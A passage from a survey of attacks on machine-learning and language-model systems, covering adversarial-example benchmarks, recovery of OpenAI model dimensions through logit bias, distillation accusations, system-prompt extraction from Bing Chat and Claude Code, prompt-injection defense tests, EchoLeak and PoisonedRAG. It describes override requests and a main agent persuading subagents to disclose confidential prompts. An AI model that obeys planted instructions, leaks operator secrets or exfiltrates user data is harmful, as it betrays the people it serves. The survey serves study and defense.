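Some defenders reply that few real attackers have this much information. Zantedeschi and colleagues call it "improbable" that an attacker would build altered images on the exact model in use. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) tests nine defenses against adaptive black-box attackers of varying strength, to see whether defenses that fail against adaptive white-box attackers might still work against weaker ones.

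In *Random Spiking and Systematic Evaluation of Defenses Against Adversarial Examples*, Ge, Chau and colleagues (2020) propose a "translucent-box" attacker, who knows the architecture, the defense, the training method and the kind of training data, but not the weights. This is close to Carlini and Wagner's limited-knowledge attacker, and Ge and colleagues agree that the attacker should know about the defense. They consider the translucent-box attacker realistic, particularly for published research, and think resisting it is worthwhile until someone finds a defense that withstands a white-box attacker.

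They also think researchers underestimate what an attacker can do without the weights. Ge and colleagues' attacker trains many surrogate models instead of the usual one, builds images that fool several at once, and sends the target only those that also fool a separate group. These attacks transferred significantly more often.

The 2017 results also weaken the defenders' reply, because attackers without the trained detector still succeeded 84% to 98% of the time. But those attackers had training data much like the owner's, and the classifiers were small. Tramèr and colleagues found that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so a defense may well stop an attacker who has only one surrogate and one attempt. Relying on this would be risky if the attacker can keep trying, as the query attacks on commercial services show.

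### What the benchmarks show

The main public scoreboard, RobustBench, tests every model with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analyzed its results for 98 CIFAR-10 models published between 2018 and 2024. The attacker may change each color value by at most 8/255, or about 0.031. The most robust model is 93.6% accurate on ordinary images and 75.28% on altered ones. In the 2018 retest, the better of the two adversarially trained models was 47% accurate on altered images with the same limit, so there has been progress, although the attacks were different.

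The 98 models average only 53.44% accuracy on altered images, and even the best one gets about a quarter of them wrong. The best model also makes more mistakes on ordinary images than the best undefended classifier, which is 99.5% accurate. On ImageNet, which has larger and more varied photographs, 30 robust models average 73.12% on ordinary images and 46.69% on images altered within a limit of 4/255.

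AutoAttack is a static attack, so these figures are upper limits on the models' accuracy against an adaptive attacker. RobustBench partly makes up for this by restricting entries to keep out defenses that merely disable gradient-based attacks, and by inviting outsiders to submit adaptive attacks.

Adversarial training has held up best under such attacks, but *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) points out that it scales poorly to large models and doesn't protect against kinds of change that were absent from training. Certified defenses come with a mathematical proof that no change below a certain size can alter the label, whatever the attacker knows. But that size is usually so small that a change can exceed it and still be invisible to people.

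## Recovering part of production language models through their interfaces

Most of the attackers discussed so far wanted a model to make a mistake. An attacker may instead want the model itself, to use it without paying or to study it in private. In 2024, two research groups showed that attackers could learn the internal dimensions of OpenAI's language models through its ordinary customer interface, and one of the groups also recovered the complete final layer of two models.

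### Solving for the weights of a small model

The simplest way to extract a model is to treat each reply as an equation. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, did this to logistic regression models, which calculate a probability p as:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

Here x is the input, w the list of weights and b a constant called the bias. Anyone who sees p can undo the last step, because w·x + b = ln(p / (1 − p)). If the spam filter reported a 71.1% chance that the advertisement was spam, the spammer could calculate ln(0.711 / 0.289) to recover the score of 0.9. The spammer knows the feature values, so each reply gives a linear equation in which only the weights and the bias are unknown. A model with d weights and one bias has d + 1 unknowns, so d + 1 replies are enough if none of the equations follows from the others. The three-feature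 filter still takes four messages, but the spammer no longer has to change one feature at a time.

Tramèr and colleagues trained models on public data sets and extracted them with 41 queries on average and 113 at most. The copies gave the same label as the originals on every input tested. At Google's price of $0.50 per thousand queries, each attack would have cost less than ten cents. On Amazon's service, they extracted a digit classifier in their own account with 650 queries in 70 seconds. A small neural network with 2,225 parameters was harder to extract because its equations have no direct solution. They instead fitted a copy to the replies from 11,125 queries, and it agreed with the original more than 99.9% of the time. Returning only labels, without probabilities, raised the number of queries by up to 100 times.

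The attacker has to know what kind of equation to write, and *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (2022), a survey of model stealing, lists the target's architecture as required knowledge. It puts the number of queries needed at one to four per parameter. At that rate, a language model with seven billion parameters would take at least seven billion queries, and nobody knows how to solve the resulting equations. Exact extraction had worked only on small networks of a simple type.

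### Why the replies reveal the width of the model

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) avoided most of these problems by targeting only the last layer.

A language model converts the prompt into a hidden vector of h numbers. It then multiplies this vector by a final weight matrix W, which has one row of h weights for each token in the vocabulary, to get one logit per token. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. The hidden size h, also called the width, is much smaller than the vocabulary. LLaMA 7B, an open-weight model from Meta, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a hidden size of 4,096, so it calculates all 32,000 logits from only 4,096 numbers.

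Consider a toy model with five tokens and a hidden size of two:

| Token | Final weights | Logit after prompt 1, hidden vector (1, 2) | Logit after prompt 2, hidden vector (3, 1) | Logit after prompt 3, hidden vector (2, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| B | 0, 1 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| C | 1, 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| D | 2, −1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| E | −1, 3 | 5 | 0 | −5 |

Suppose an attacker sees the logits but not the weights or the hidden vectors. The third column of logits is the second minus the first, so it contains nothing new. Every further prompt would also give a combination of the first two columns, because the hidden vector has only two numbers in it. The rank of a matrix is the number of its columns that are not combinations of the others. The attacker keeps adding replies until the rank stops rising, and the value at which it stops is the hidden size. In general, if Q is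 the matrix of replies, then

Q = W · H

where the columns of H are the hidden vectors. W has h columns and H has h rows, so the rank of Q can't be higher than h.

Computers round their results, so in practice no reply is an exact combination of the others. Carlini and colleagues therefore calculated the singular values of Q, which measure how much each independent direction contributes to the replies, and looked for a sudden drop. They tested this on six open-weight models of known size, and their estimate was within one of the true size for five of them. For GPT-2 Small they got 757 instead of 768. They then found that the model uses only 757 directions at its normal numerical precision.

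The replies also reveal the final weights, but in a scrambled form. In the toy model, the attacker can use the first two columns of logits in place of W. The row for C is the sum of the rows for A and B, as in the true weights, but the numbers are different, and no further prompts would correct them. If the developer doubled every final weight and halved every hidden vector, for instance, the replies would be identical. The attacker recovers W · G, where G is an unknown h × h matrix. For a model with the dimensions of LLaMA 7B, G has about 17 million entries and W has 131 million. Carlini and colleagues show that part of this ambiguity is unavoidable in a transformer, the design that nearly all language models use.

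### Getting all the logits from five log-probabilities

No commercial service returned every logit. OpenAI's interface returned log-probabilities for the five most likely tokens. It also let customers set a "logit bias", which adds a number between −100 and 100 to the logits of chosen tokens. Developers use it to discourage certain words or force the output into a certain format.

An attacker can use the logit bias to bring any token into the top five. Suppose the toy interface returns only the top two. After prompt 1, these are E and C, and the attacker learns nothing about D. The attacker then repeats the prompt with a bias of 10 on D, whose logit rises from 0 to 10. The interface now returns −0.008 for D and −5.008 for E. D is 5 ahead, but 10 of that is the bias, so D's real logit must be 5 below E's. The general formula is

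zᵢ − z_R = yᵢ − y_R − B

where z is a logit, y the log-probability returned with the bias in place, B the bias on token i, and R a token that the attacker leaves alone as a reference. Softmax subtracts the same amount from every token's logit, so this amount cancels out. The attacker learns every logit relative to the reference, and this is enough for the rank calculation.

With five visible tokens, each query gives four new logits, so a vocabulary of 100,000 takes 25,000 queries per prompt. Carlini and colleagues reduced the number of queries in two ways. An attacker who wants just the hidden size, h, needs logits for only slightly more than h tokens. The attacker can also use the biases to make the model repeat one token many times. Each repetition extends the prompt, so one query returns logits for many different prompts.

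### What the attacks recovered and at what cost

OpenAI gave Carlini and colleagues permission to attack five models available on January 1, 2024. The researchers assumed an attacker who knew nothing about the parameters and had access only to the interface.

| Model | Hidden size | Cost of finding the size | Cost of the final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
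| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Not published | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Not published | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five sizes were correct and asked the researchers not to publish the last two. The researchers extracted the final layer of ada and babbage, with a typical error of less than 0.001 per weight after allowing for G. They did not try this on the other three models, to protect the weights, although they write in one sentence that the full attack worked on all five. They could also tell from the replies of ada and babbage which of two common normalization methods the models used.

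Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, discovered the same weakness independently. In February 2024 they collected nearly 6,000 full replies from a version of gpt-3.5-turbo, and the singular values dropped between the 4,600th and the 4,650th. They think a width in that range is too high, because any corrupted replies would add to the rank, and developers usually choose powers of two. They therefore estimate the width at 4,096. Public models of that width mostly have about seven billion parameters, so they guess that gpt-3.5-turbo used a similar number at a time, though it may have had many more in total. OpenAI has not confirmed either number, and the second is much less certain than the first.

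The attack recovers only a small part of the model. In a model with the dimensions of LLaMA 7B, the final layer holds about 2% of the parameters, and the attacker learns those only up to the unknown matrix G. Carlini and colleagues see no obvious way to reach the next layer, because the earlier calculations are not linear and the rank argument no longer applies. They also know of no immediate practical use for the stolen layer. The attack matters because the attacker started with no inside information and learned exact facts about a commercial model's weights.

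### What the providers changed

Carlini and colleagues told the affected companies before publication, and OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. The researchers had suggested several defenses, including stopping customers from using logit bias and log-probabilities in the same query.

The attack is still possible, because an attacker who sees only the model's chosen token can raise the bias on D until the model outputs D instead of E. In the toy model this happens when the bias passes 5, so the gap between the two logits is 5. Label-only attacks use the same kind of search to find a decision boundary. The best version that Carlini and colleagues tested adjusts many tokens at once and needs 3.7 queries per logit, compared with 0.25 when log-probabilities are available. They estimate that having both logit bias and log-probabilities makes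 the attack about ten times cheaper. At that ratio, the cost of finding the size of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct would rise from $200 to about $2,000, still a small sum for a competitor.

Finlayson and colleagues estimate a larger increase in cost, from $512 to $16,384 for a model like gpt-3.5-turbo. Their estimate assumes eight queries per token. At the precision they specify, an ordinary binary search would need about 27 and the better method needs 3.7, so the cost depends heavily on the algorithm. They also note that an attacker has to pay it only once. With enough full replies from one model, anyone can work out the rest of a new reply from a small part of it, which reduces the number of queries from 20,000 to about 800 where log-probabilities are available. The first attacker could publish the collected replies for others to use.

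Removing logit bias altogether would be more effective, but customers would lose a useful feature. Finlayson and colleagues knew of no way to recover full replies without logit bias, though Carlini and colleagues suspect that other settings, such as those controlling how randomly the model picks words, could leak the same information. A provider could also mislead the attacker by adding fake dimensions to the final layer. Carlini and colleagues used this method to make GPT-2 Small look 1,024 dimensions wide without materially affecting its predictions.

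Not everyone wants the leak closed, because it can help customers identify a model. Two different models almost never share the same set of possible replies, so customers could check whether a provider had replaced a model without telling them, or was selling someone else's open-weight model under its own name. Finlayson and colleagues think these benefits outweigh the harm, partly because knowing a model's width doesn't help a competitor build a better one.

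Log-probabilities can also leak information about the input. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, tested models that answer questions about images and found that the top logits alone could reveal details of the image unrelated to the question. This matters when the person who sees the logits isn't meant to see the image.

### Fine-tuning services

A provider that hides log-probabilities may still reveal them through another service. *Fun-tuning* (2025) describes an example involving Google's Gemini models, which customers could fine-tune on their own examples. The fine-tuning service reported the training loss, a measure of how unlikely the model was to produce the desired output.

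The attacker submits a single training example whose input contains the text under test and whose output is what the attacker wants the model to produce. The attacker also sets the learning rate, which controls how much training changes the model, so low that the model barely changes and the reported loss reflects the original model. By submitting many versions of the input and keeping those with the lowest loss, the attacker can search for text that makes the model follow planted instructions.

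This attack is score-based, but the model returns no scores, so it uses the losses reported during fine-tuning instead. The researchers first had to check that these losses were reliable, since some services multiply the customer's learning rate by a hidden value. After partly reverse-engineering the losses, they concluded that these were a good substitute for the missing log-probabilities. Removing the loss would stop the attack, but customers need it to tell whether their fine-tuning is working.

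### Copying what a model does

Carlini and colleagues leave open whether extracting weights is a greater threat to developers than distillation by a competitor. *Can't Hide Behind the API* (2024) shows that distillation works on commercial embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers that search engines can compare. The researchers collected these lists from OpenAI and Cohere and trained freely available models to closely reproduce them. The companies could not have withheld the lists, because they are what customers pay for.

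Since February 2026, American developers have accused Chinese competitors of doing this to chat models on a large scale. Anthropic claims in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy developer could easily reach, so the provider has to link the accounts to notice anything unusual. OpenAI similarly accused DeepSeek in a February letter to a committee of the US House of Representatives, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. Google DeepMind also reported attempts to copy its models but did not name anyone, and the three companies that Anthropic accused did not respond publicly at the time, according to Mint's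 *American labs say China's AI tigers are copycats*.

Anthropic published much larger numbers in September, as reported in Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026). It attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, more than 23 million in the same period to Moonshot, and 12.1 million in two weeks of July to DeepSeek. It claims that Alibaba added a fixed instruction to each request that made Claude write out its reasoning before answering, and that Moonshot secretly forwarded its own customers' questions to Claude. Forwarded questions would be hard to spot by their content because real people wrote them.

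Outsiders can verify little of this because the attributions rest on account records that only Anthropic has. Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026) notes that the company has consistently supported export restrictions on China. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI made similar accusations in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), but some of their dates can't be right. They list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and the agencies themselves say R1 came out early that year. The number of exchanges also measures only how much text a competitor collected, not how much that text improved its model.

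Developers consider the model's written reasoning the most valuable part of a reply for distillation, because it shows how the model reached its answer. Access to this text also reduced the number of queries needed for a jailbreak in Kaneko and Baldwin's experiments. Anthropic now restricts access to it, and KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* describes some of the measures. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, only the organization that made a request can use the reasoning record it produces, and two filters screen for attempts to extract the full reasoning. Since September 24, Anthropic has also charged for some of the requests it blocks. This raises the cost of getting caught, which matters far more in Debenedetti and colleagues' formula than the cost of an ordinary query.

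According to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, Anthropic claimed on October 12 that distillers were extracting 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens than before, and that its safety system wrongly flagged less than 0.1% of requests. Anthropic measured both figures itself, and nobody outside the company has audited them. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* reports that Anthropic admits it doesn't know how long the protections will hold, and that several developers had to change their software to keep working with Claude.

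The US agencies recommend that providers also alter their replies to suspected distillers without telling them, for example by varying the answers. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports that the agencies also suggest switching these users to a weaker model. A legitimate customer flagged by mistake would get worse answers and have no way of knowing why. These measures work only on people who query the model directly, and a competitor can also buy the conversations that other people have had with it, as Martindale points out in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

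## Secret system prompts, from Bing Chat to the present

Many companies build applications on language models that anyone can rent or download, so they can hope to keep secret only how they have set the model up. Most of that setup is in the system prompt, the operator's instructions, which users normally don't see. Microsoft announced a chat version of its Bing search engine on February 7, 2023, and the next day a Stanford student, Kevin Liu, got it to print its system prompt, according to Ars Technica's *AI-powered Bing Chat spills its secrets via prompt injection attack* (2023).

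Liu told the chatbot to disregard its earlier instructions and write out the text at the start of the document. This could work because the model reads its instructions and the conversation as one text. The instructions gave the chatbot the codename Sydney and told it not to reveal that name. They also covered its tone and the requests it should decline, such as those for jokes that could hurt a group of people. Another rule told it to refuse to disclose the rules because they were "confidential and permanent" (Willison, 2023).

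A language model can invent a convincing set of instructions, so Liu's output alone was weak evidence that the list was real. The day after his discovery, another student, Marvin von Hagen, posed as an OpenAI developer and obtained the same list, which would be unlikely if the model were making it up. On February 14 a Microsoft spokesperson confirmed to The Verge that the list was genuine. BGR reported that Sydney had been the internal codename for an earlier chat project. Liu's original request stopped working within days, but he soon found another that worked.

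### What an attacker may want to know

The system prompt is only one part of an application's configuration. An attacker might want to know about any of the following:

- The system prompt, including its rules and the exceptions to them.
- The tools the model can use, such as a database search or a payment function, and what each has permission to do. An attacker who wants the model to misuse a tool needs to know that the tool exists and, often, the format for calling it.
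- The model version, which lets the attacker rehearse on the same model elsewhere.
- The retrieval settings, meaning which documents the application searches and how many it passes to the model. These determine whether a document that the attacker plants will ever reach the model.
- The filters that check requests and replies, along with any hidden test prompts that serve as an alarm.
- The memory, or what the application keeps from earlier conversations.

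An attacker can work out much of this from ordinary replies. In *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*, Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023) set up 60 test services using six models. They extracted each service's prompt, gave it to all six models, and picked the model whose replies most resembled the service's. They identified the right model 71.7% of the time, compared with about 17% for random guessing.

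### Measuring extraction

Zhang and colleagues also measured how often an attacker could recover a prompt. They wrote five requests that asked a model, in different ways, to repeat what it had been told, and had GPT-4 write 100 variations. They tried these on 11 models that had been given prompts from three collections, so they could compare each result with the original. The attacker could send about 100 queries and saw only the text of the replies.

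They counted an extraction as approximately correct if it contained at least 90% of the prompt's tokens in the right order. Averaged over the three collections, this happened for 86% of prompts on GPT-4 and between 68% and 95% on the other models. They recovered every sentence word for word for 63% of prompts on GPT-4. These rates are for models with no instruction to keep the prompt secret and no filter. Extracting one prompt from GPT-4 cost less than a dollar.

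A real attacker doesn't have the original prompt to compare with, so Zhang and colleagues checked whether the extractions agreed with each other, as Liu's and von Hagen's had. They trained a small language model on 16,000 extractions of known prompts to estimate how much of the real prompt an extraction contained, given the other extractions from the same service. The attacker keeps the extraction with the highest estimate. When the estimate was above 90%, the extraction was correct more than 90% of the time on all the models they report except the weakest, Alpaca-7B, where it was correct 80% of the time.

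Zhang and colleagues then tried real services, which had defenses. Bing Chat refused a request in English, probably because a filter blocked replies that copied the prompt, but it answered when asked for the text in Japanese. Translating the reply back gave the instructions, including one not to discuss them. The researchers also extracted Claude 3's prompt in several languages. These versions agreed with one another but lacked three sentences of an already public version and contained one new sentence. The researchers think Anthropic had probably changed the prompt in the meantime.

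Agreement between extractions is weaker evidence when a model may have no hidden prompt. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Just Ask* that their automated agent extracted the system prompts of all 41 commercial models it questioned. They counted an extraction as successful if different requests produced similar descriptions. But only 2% of the results were actual prompt text, and 68% contained little more than the model's identity and general principles such as being helpful and honest. Eleven models named the wrong developer, which Zheng and colleagues attribute to training on other models' outputs. A model with no system prompt could give such answers from its training. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their score measures agreement, not accuracy, although the two were closely correlated in tests with known prompts.

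Longer prompts are also harder to extract in full. In *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested an existing attack on prompts ranging from about 100 tokens to more than 4,000, the longest from commercial services. Its accuracy fell as the prompts became longer and more structured, and fell further when the application returned only the final answer, without the model's reasoning and tool calls. Their own method first recovers the outline of a prompt, then uses separate queries to extract each part. On chatbots running GPT-4o, it recovered 31% of the keywords that describe what the prompt does, compared with 20% for the best of five earlier attacks.

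### Claude Code's instructions

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, runs on the customer's own computer and hands some of its work to subagents, helper programs with their own instructions. Zheng and colleagues asked it for its system prompt so they could compare it with those of its subagents, and it printed 6,973 tokens of instructions. The subagents refused the same request at first, but the main agent got them to disclose their prompts after the researchers told it to try persuasion.

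The text included detailed operating rules. One subagent could read files but not change them, while another had rules about which commands it could run in a customer's code repository. The main agent's security policy allowed help with authorized security testing but not with destructive techniques.

Zheng and colleagues could check part of this because others had taken apart the software package that customers install and found the prompts inside. For the subagent that explores files, the extracted instructions scored 0.94 for similarity of meaning to the prompt in the package, where 1 would be identical. Anthropic had delivered the supposedly hidden text to every customer, and anyone willing to decompile the package could read it without querying the model. When a prompt stays on the provider's servers, an attacker at least has to extract it from the model's replies.

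### Nine defenses against an attacker who keeps trying

The simplest defense is to tell the model not to reveal its instructions. Bing Chat had such a rule, but Zheng and colleagues found that a rule of this kind made little difference on four newer models. The extracted text had an average similarity to the real prompt of 0.72 without the rule and 0.68 with it. Adding a long description of known extraction methods to the prompt, so that the model could recognize them, lowered the similarity to 0.59.

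*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) tested nine configurations in April 2026 with more than 20,000 attacks. Three credentials, such as an access token, were placed in the system prompt of an assistant running on Gemini 2.5 Pro with its safety filters switched off. An attacking program, also running on Gemini, wrote ten requests per round, scored the replies, and reworked the most successful requests for the next round. Each leaked credential added 0.3 to a reply's score, the assistant's name added 0.1, and each run of at least seven words copied from the prompt added 0.05. The table shows how long each defense lasted before a reply scored 0.9, which in practice meant that all three credentials had leaked.

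| Defense | Rounds until a score of 0.9 |
|---|---|
| None | 9 |
| Pattern rules and a second model that screen requests | 39 |
| Security rules in the system prompt | 49 |
| Tags around the user's text, which the model should treat as data | 84 |
| Ranking the system prompt above the user's text | 247 |
| Security rules at both the start and the end of the prompt | 277 |
| All of the defenses except the output filter | Not reached in 500 |
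| Output filter alone | Not reached in 500 |
| All of the defenses | Not reached in 500 |

The output filter is ordinary application code that blocks any reply containing a piece of the system prompt. The two configurations that included it leaked nothing. Deep and colleagues report 15,000 attacks in total, although the six runs of 5,000 they describe would make 30,000. They conclude that a model can't be trusted to protect its own secrets.

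Short tests would have missed most of these failures. The defense with security rules at both ends of the prompt had a worst score of 0.05 after 25 rounds, but it reached 0.95 in round 277, after a long period in which almost nothing leaked. The combination without the output filter did better than the conclusion suggests. It leaked 23 times in 5,000 attacks, but its worst score, 0.10, is too low for even one credential to have leaked.

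Deep and colleagues also ran the undefended assistant on three models with their normal safety settings. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 revealed everything within 10 rounds, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 300 rounds to reveal all three credentials in one reply. Each model attacked a copy of itself, so Claude's slower result could reflect a weaker attacker as well as a stronger defender.

### What an output filter can and cannot catch

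An output filter that compares strings catches exact copies of secret text, however the attacker got the model to produce them. But it will miss a credential that the model has encoded or spelled out one letter at a time, and rules that the model has translated or paraphrased.

Zhang and colleagues had already shown this in a test of a similar filter, which blocked any reply that shared five consecutive words with the prompt. The filter reduced the success rate of their original attack to zero on three models, including GPT-4. They then asked models to disguise the text, for example by putting a symbol between the words, and removed the disguise afterwards. This recovered between 68% and 80% of prompts from Llama-2-chat 70B, an average of 35% from a 33-billion-parameter Vicuna model, and almost none from Alpaca-7B, which was too weak to follow the instructions. Better models may therefore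 be harder to protect with such a filter.

Deep and colleagues' attacker made thousands of attempts without getting past the filter, but their scoring could not have recognized most ways of getting past it because, like the filter, it detected only exact copies. A reply containing an encoded credential would have scored zero, so nothing would have led the attacking program to build on that request. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that both the filter and the score miss paraphrases and encodings. Their result shows that the filter reliably blocks exact copies, but not that the prompt stayed secret. They work for Swept AI, which sells security testing, and recommend such testing in the paper.

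The scoring also gave the attacker an unrealistic advantage. Deep and colleagues call the setting black-box, but the program scored each reply by checking it against the real credentials. An outsider could recognize something that looked like a password but would have to try it to confirm that it was genuine.

The filter's decisions can also leak information. If a provider blocks every reply that contains a credential, an attacker can ask the model to repeat a guess and learn from the block that the guess was right. This is of little use against a long random token, but could work for a short code with few possible values. A filter that blocks shorter matches would also block more harmless replies, and Deep and colleagues don't report how often theirs blocked harmless replies.

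### To publish or to keep secret

In March 2024, Amanda Askell of Anthropic posted a version of Claude 3's system prompt on Twitter. xAI released the prompt for its Grok chatbot on GitHub in 2025. Zheng and colleagues checked the prompt they extracted from Grok 4.1 Fast against that text and found a similarity of 0.89.

Other providers keep their prompts confidential, mainly for commercial reasons. If two companies use the same underlying model, the prompt may be most of what distinguishes their products. Zhang and colleagues argue that someone with the prompt can essentially reproduce the service, and people buy and sell prompts on marketplaces. The other reason is security, since a prompt can reveal when the model makes exceptions to its safety rules. Zheng and colleagues therefore describe extraction as reconnaissance for later attacks. If the model gives detailed answers in an educational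 context, for instance, the attacker can claim to be a teacher.

Secret system prompts often leak, which is an argument for publishing them. A provider that expects a leak also has a reason to write a prompt that does no harm when it becomes public. Publication lets users see the instructions that shape the answers they get, such as Bing Chat's rule against writing jokes about influential politicians, but only if the provider keeps the published text up to date. The three sentences missing from the Claude 3 extraction dealt with controversial topics, stereotyping and views that Claude disagrees with, and users might want to know when instructions like these are removed. Publishing one product's prompt also reveals nothing about a company's other products. Zheng and colleagues got Claude Code's prompt by asking for it.

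OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance for software developers, says in *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* that developers should not treat the system prompt as a secret or use it as a security control. Passwords and access tokens belong in systems that the model can't read directly, and software outside the model should decide who may do what. In one of OWASP's examples, a bank chatbot's prompt includes a daily transaction limit of $5,000. Learning the limit does not by itself let a customer exceed it, but if only the model enforces the limit, a customer who talks the model out of the rule can move any amount.

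A company can follow this advice under either policy. It can keep its prompt confidential to make copying harder and still design the application so that a leak gives no one any further access.

### What the attacker gains from the configuration

An attacker can log in with a leaked credential, but the value of the rest of the configuration is harder to measure. Li and colleagues tried to measure it by comparing how often an attacker could make an application follow planted instructions when the attacker had an extracted prompt and when they did not. Even the prompts from the least effective extraction method raised the success rate on chatbots by 6.67 percentage points, or ten more successes among the 150 prompts tested.

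The comparison doesn't isolate the value of knowing the prompt, because the two attacks used different wording. The attacker without the prompt told the chatbot to ignore its instructions and print a certain sentence, while the attacker with the prompt presented that sentence as confirmation that the chatbot had received the text that followed, which was the extracted prompt. Some of the gain may have come from the gentler wording. Putting an invented prompt in the second message would have separated the two effects.

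Better extraction helped much more with agents that operate a phone, browser or computer than with chatbots. Li and colleagues' method improved on earlier extraction methods by an average of 30.5% on this measure for agents and 6.0% for chatbots. In the agent attack, the attacker learned from the extracted prompt which action to name. An attacker without it could only tell the agent to do the task and use no other action. Tool names and formats are therefore probably more useful to an attacker than the wording of the chatbot's rules, though the wording of the attack also differed in this comparison.

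OWASP points out that attackers can almost certainly work out many of an application's restrictions by using it and watching its replies, without extracting the prompt. Deep and colleagues' attacker found in this way that the assistant blocked requests mentioning the "system prompt" but answered a request that used a different term for the same thing. It kept using the new term and escalated to a near-complete leak. A secret prompt gives less protection against an attacker who can experiment like this than against one who plants text in a document and never sees the reply.

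## Attackers who see neither the prompt nor the reply

Most of the attackers described so far sent their inputs to the target themselves. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in an email or a web page and has to wait for another person's assistant to read them. As with Bing Chat, the model reads everything as one text and doesn't reliably distinguish instructions from the material it is meant to work on.

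In the purest case the attacker is blind. A blind attacker can place text where a system may read it, but does not see:

- the user's request
- the system prompt
- the other documents that the system gives the model along with the planted one
- the outcome

A blind attacker may still know a lot about the model. They may have its weights, which makes them a white-box attacker of the model even though they can't see the conversation they are attacking. Or they may have practiced on their own copy of the application, where they could read every reply.

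### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their company's emails and documents. In January 2025, the security company Aim Security found that an outsider could make Copilot leak this material by sending an email, according to SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025). Aim named the vulnerability EchoLeak and published the details in June.

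*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) breaks the attack on Copilot into an email from the attacker, Copilot's access to the organization's content, its tendency to follow instructions in retrieved text, and a way to send data out. Reddy and Gujral report in *EchoLeak* that one email was enough, but it had to evade a Microsoft classifier that looked for injected instructions and get around a step that redacted links.

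The sender needed an employee's address and a reason to think the company used Copilot. Copilot retrieves material related to a question, so the sender also had to guess a subject an employee would ask about. Getting past the classifier and the link redaction required knowledge of the product but not of the victim, and anyone who can get a Copilot account can gain that knowledge by sending emails to themselves.

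The sender did not need an account at the target company, and nobody there had to click on anything. The sender also did not need to see the employee's question or the company's files, because Copilot had access to both and the planted instructions could refer to them in general terms.

The stolen data could reach the attacker in a web address. An address can contain extra text after the server's name, and the server's owner can read that text in the log of incoming requests. Willison (2025) explains in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* that in the usual version of this attack, the assistant puts private data into a link's address, and the data leaves when the user clicks. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier attack on Copilot that worked this way and that Microsoft fixed in July 2024, whereas EchoLeak did not require a click.

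The sender would therefore learn when an attack succeeded but not why one failed. If no request arrived, perhaps nobody had asked about the right subject, or the classifier had caught the email, or the model had ignored it. Each explanation calls for a different change to the email.

Microsoft rated the vulnerability critical and fixed it on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install, according to Information Security Buzz. Microsoft gave EchoLeak a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Microsoft said nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. EchoLeak is therefore evidence that the attack was possible, but not of how often it would have worked on real companies.

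A similar attack, ShadowLeak, targeted ChatGPT's Deep Research when a user had connected it to Gmail. An email with visually hidden instructions told the research agent to find sensitive data in the inbox and visit a web address containing that data. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's company might find no trace of it on its own computers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* says the attack was reported in June 2025 and fixed in early August, and that this case was not evidence of a campaign against real victims either.

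### Planting texts in a collection

Copilot's search step is an example of retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. A program called a retriever converts the question and each text in a collection into a list of numbers, then calculates how similar each text's list is to the question's. It passes the most similar texts, often five, to the language model along with the question.

In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) planted false texts in such collections. Their attacker picks a question, such as who runs OpenAI, and a wrong answer, such as Tim Cook. The attacker knows the exact wording of the question but can't read the collection or query the language model, and so can't see the competing documents or the outcome.

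A planted text works only if the retriever ranks it among the texts most similar to the question and the model gives the wrong answer after reading it. Zou and colleagues write a separate part of the text for each condition. For the second, they ask a language model to write a short passage supporting the false claim, then check that a model gives the wrong answer when the passage is its only source. Getting a passage that passed this check took two or three queries on average.

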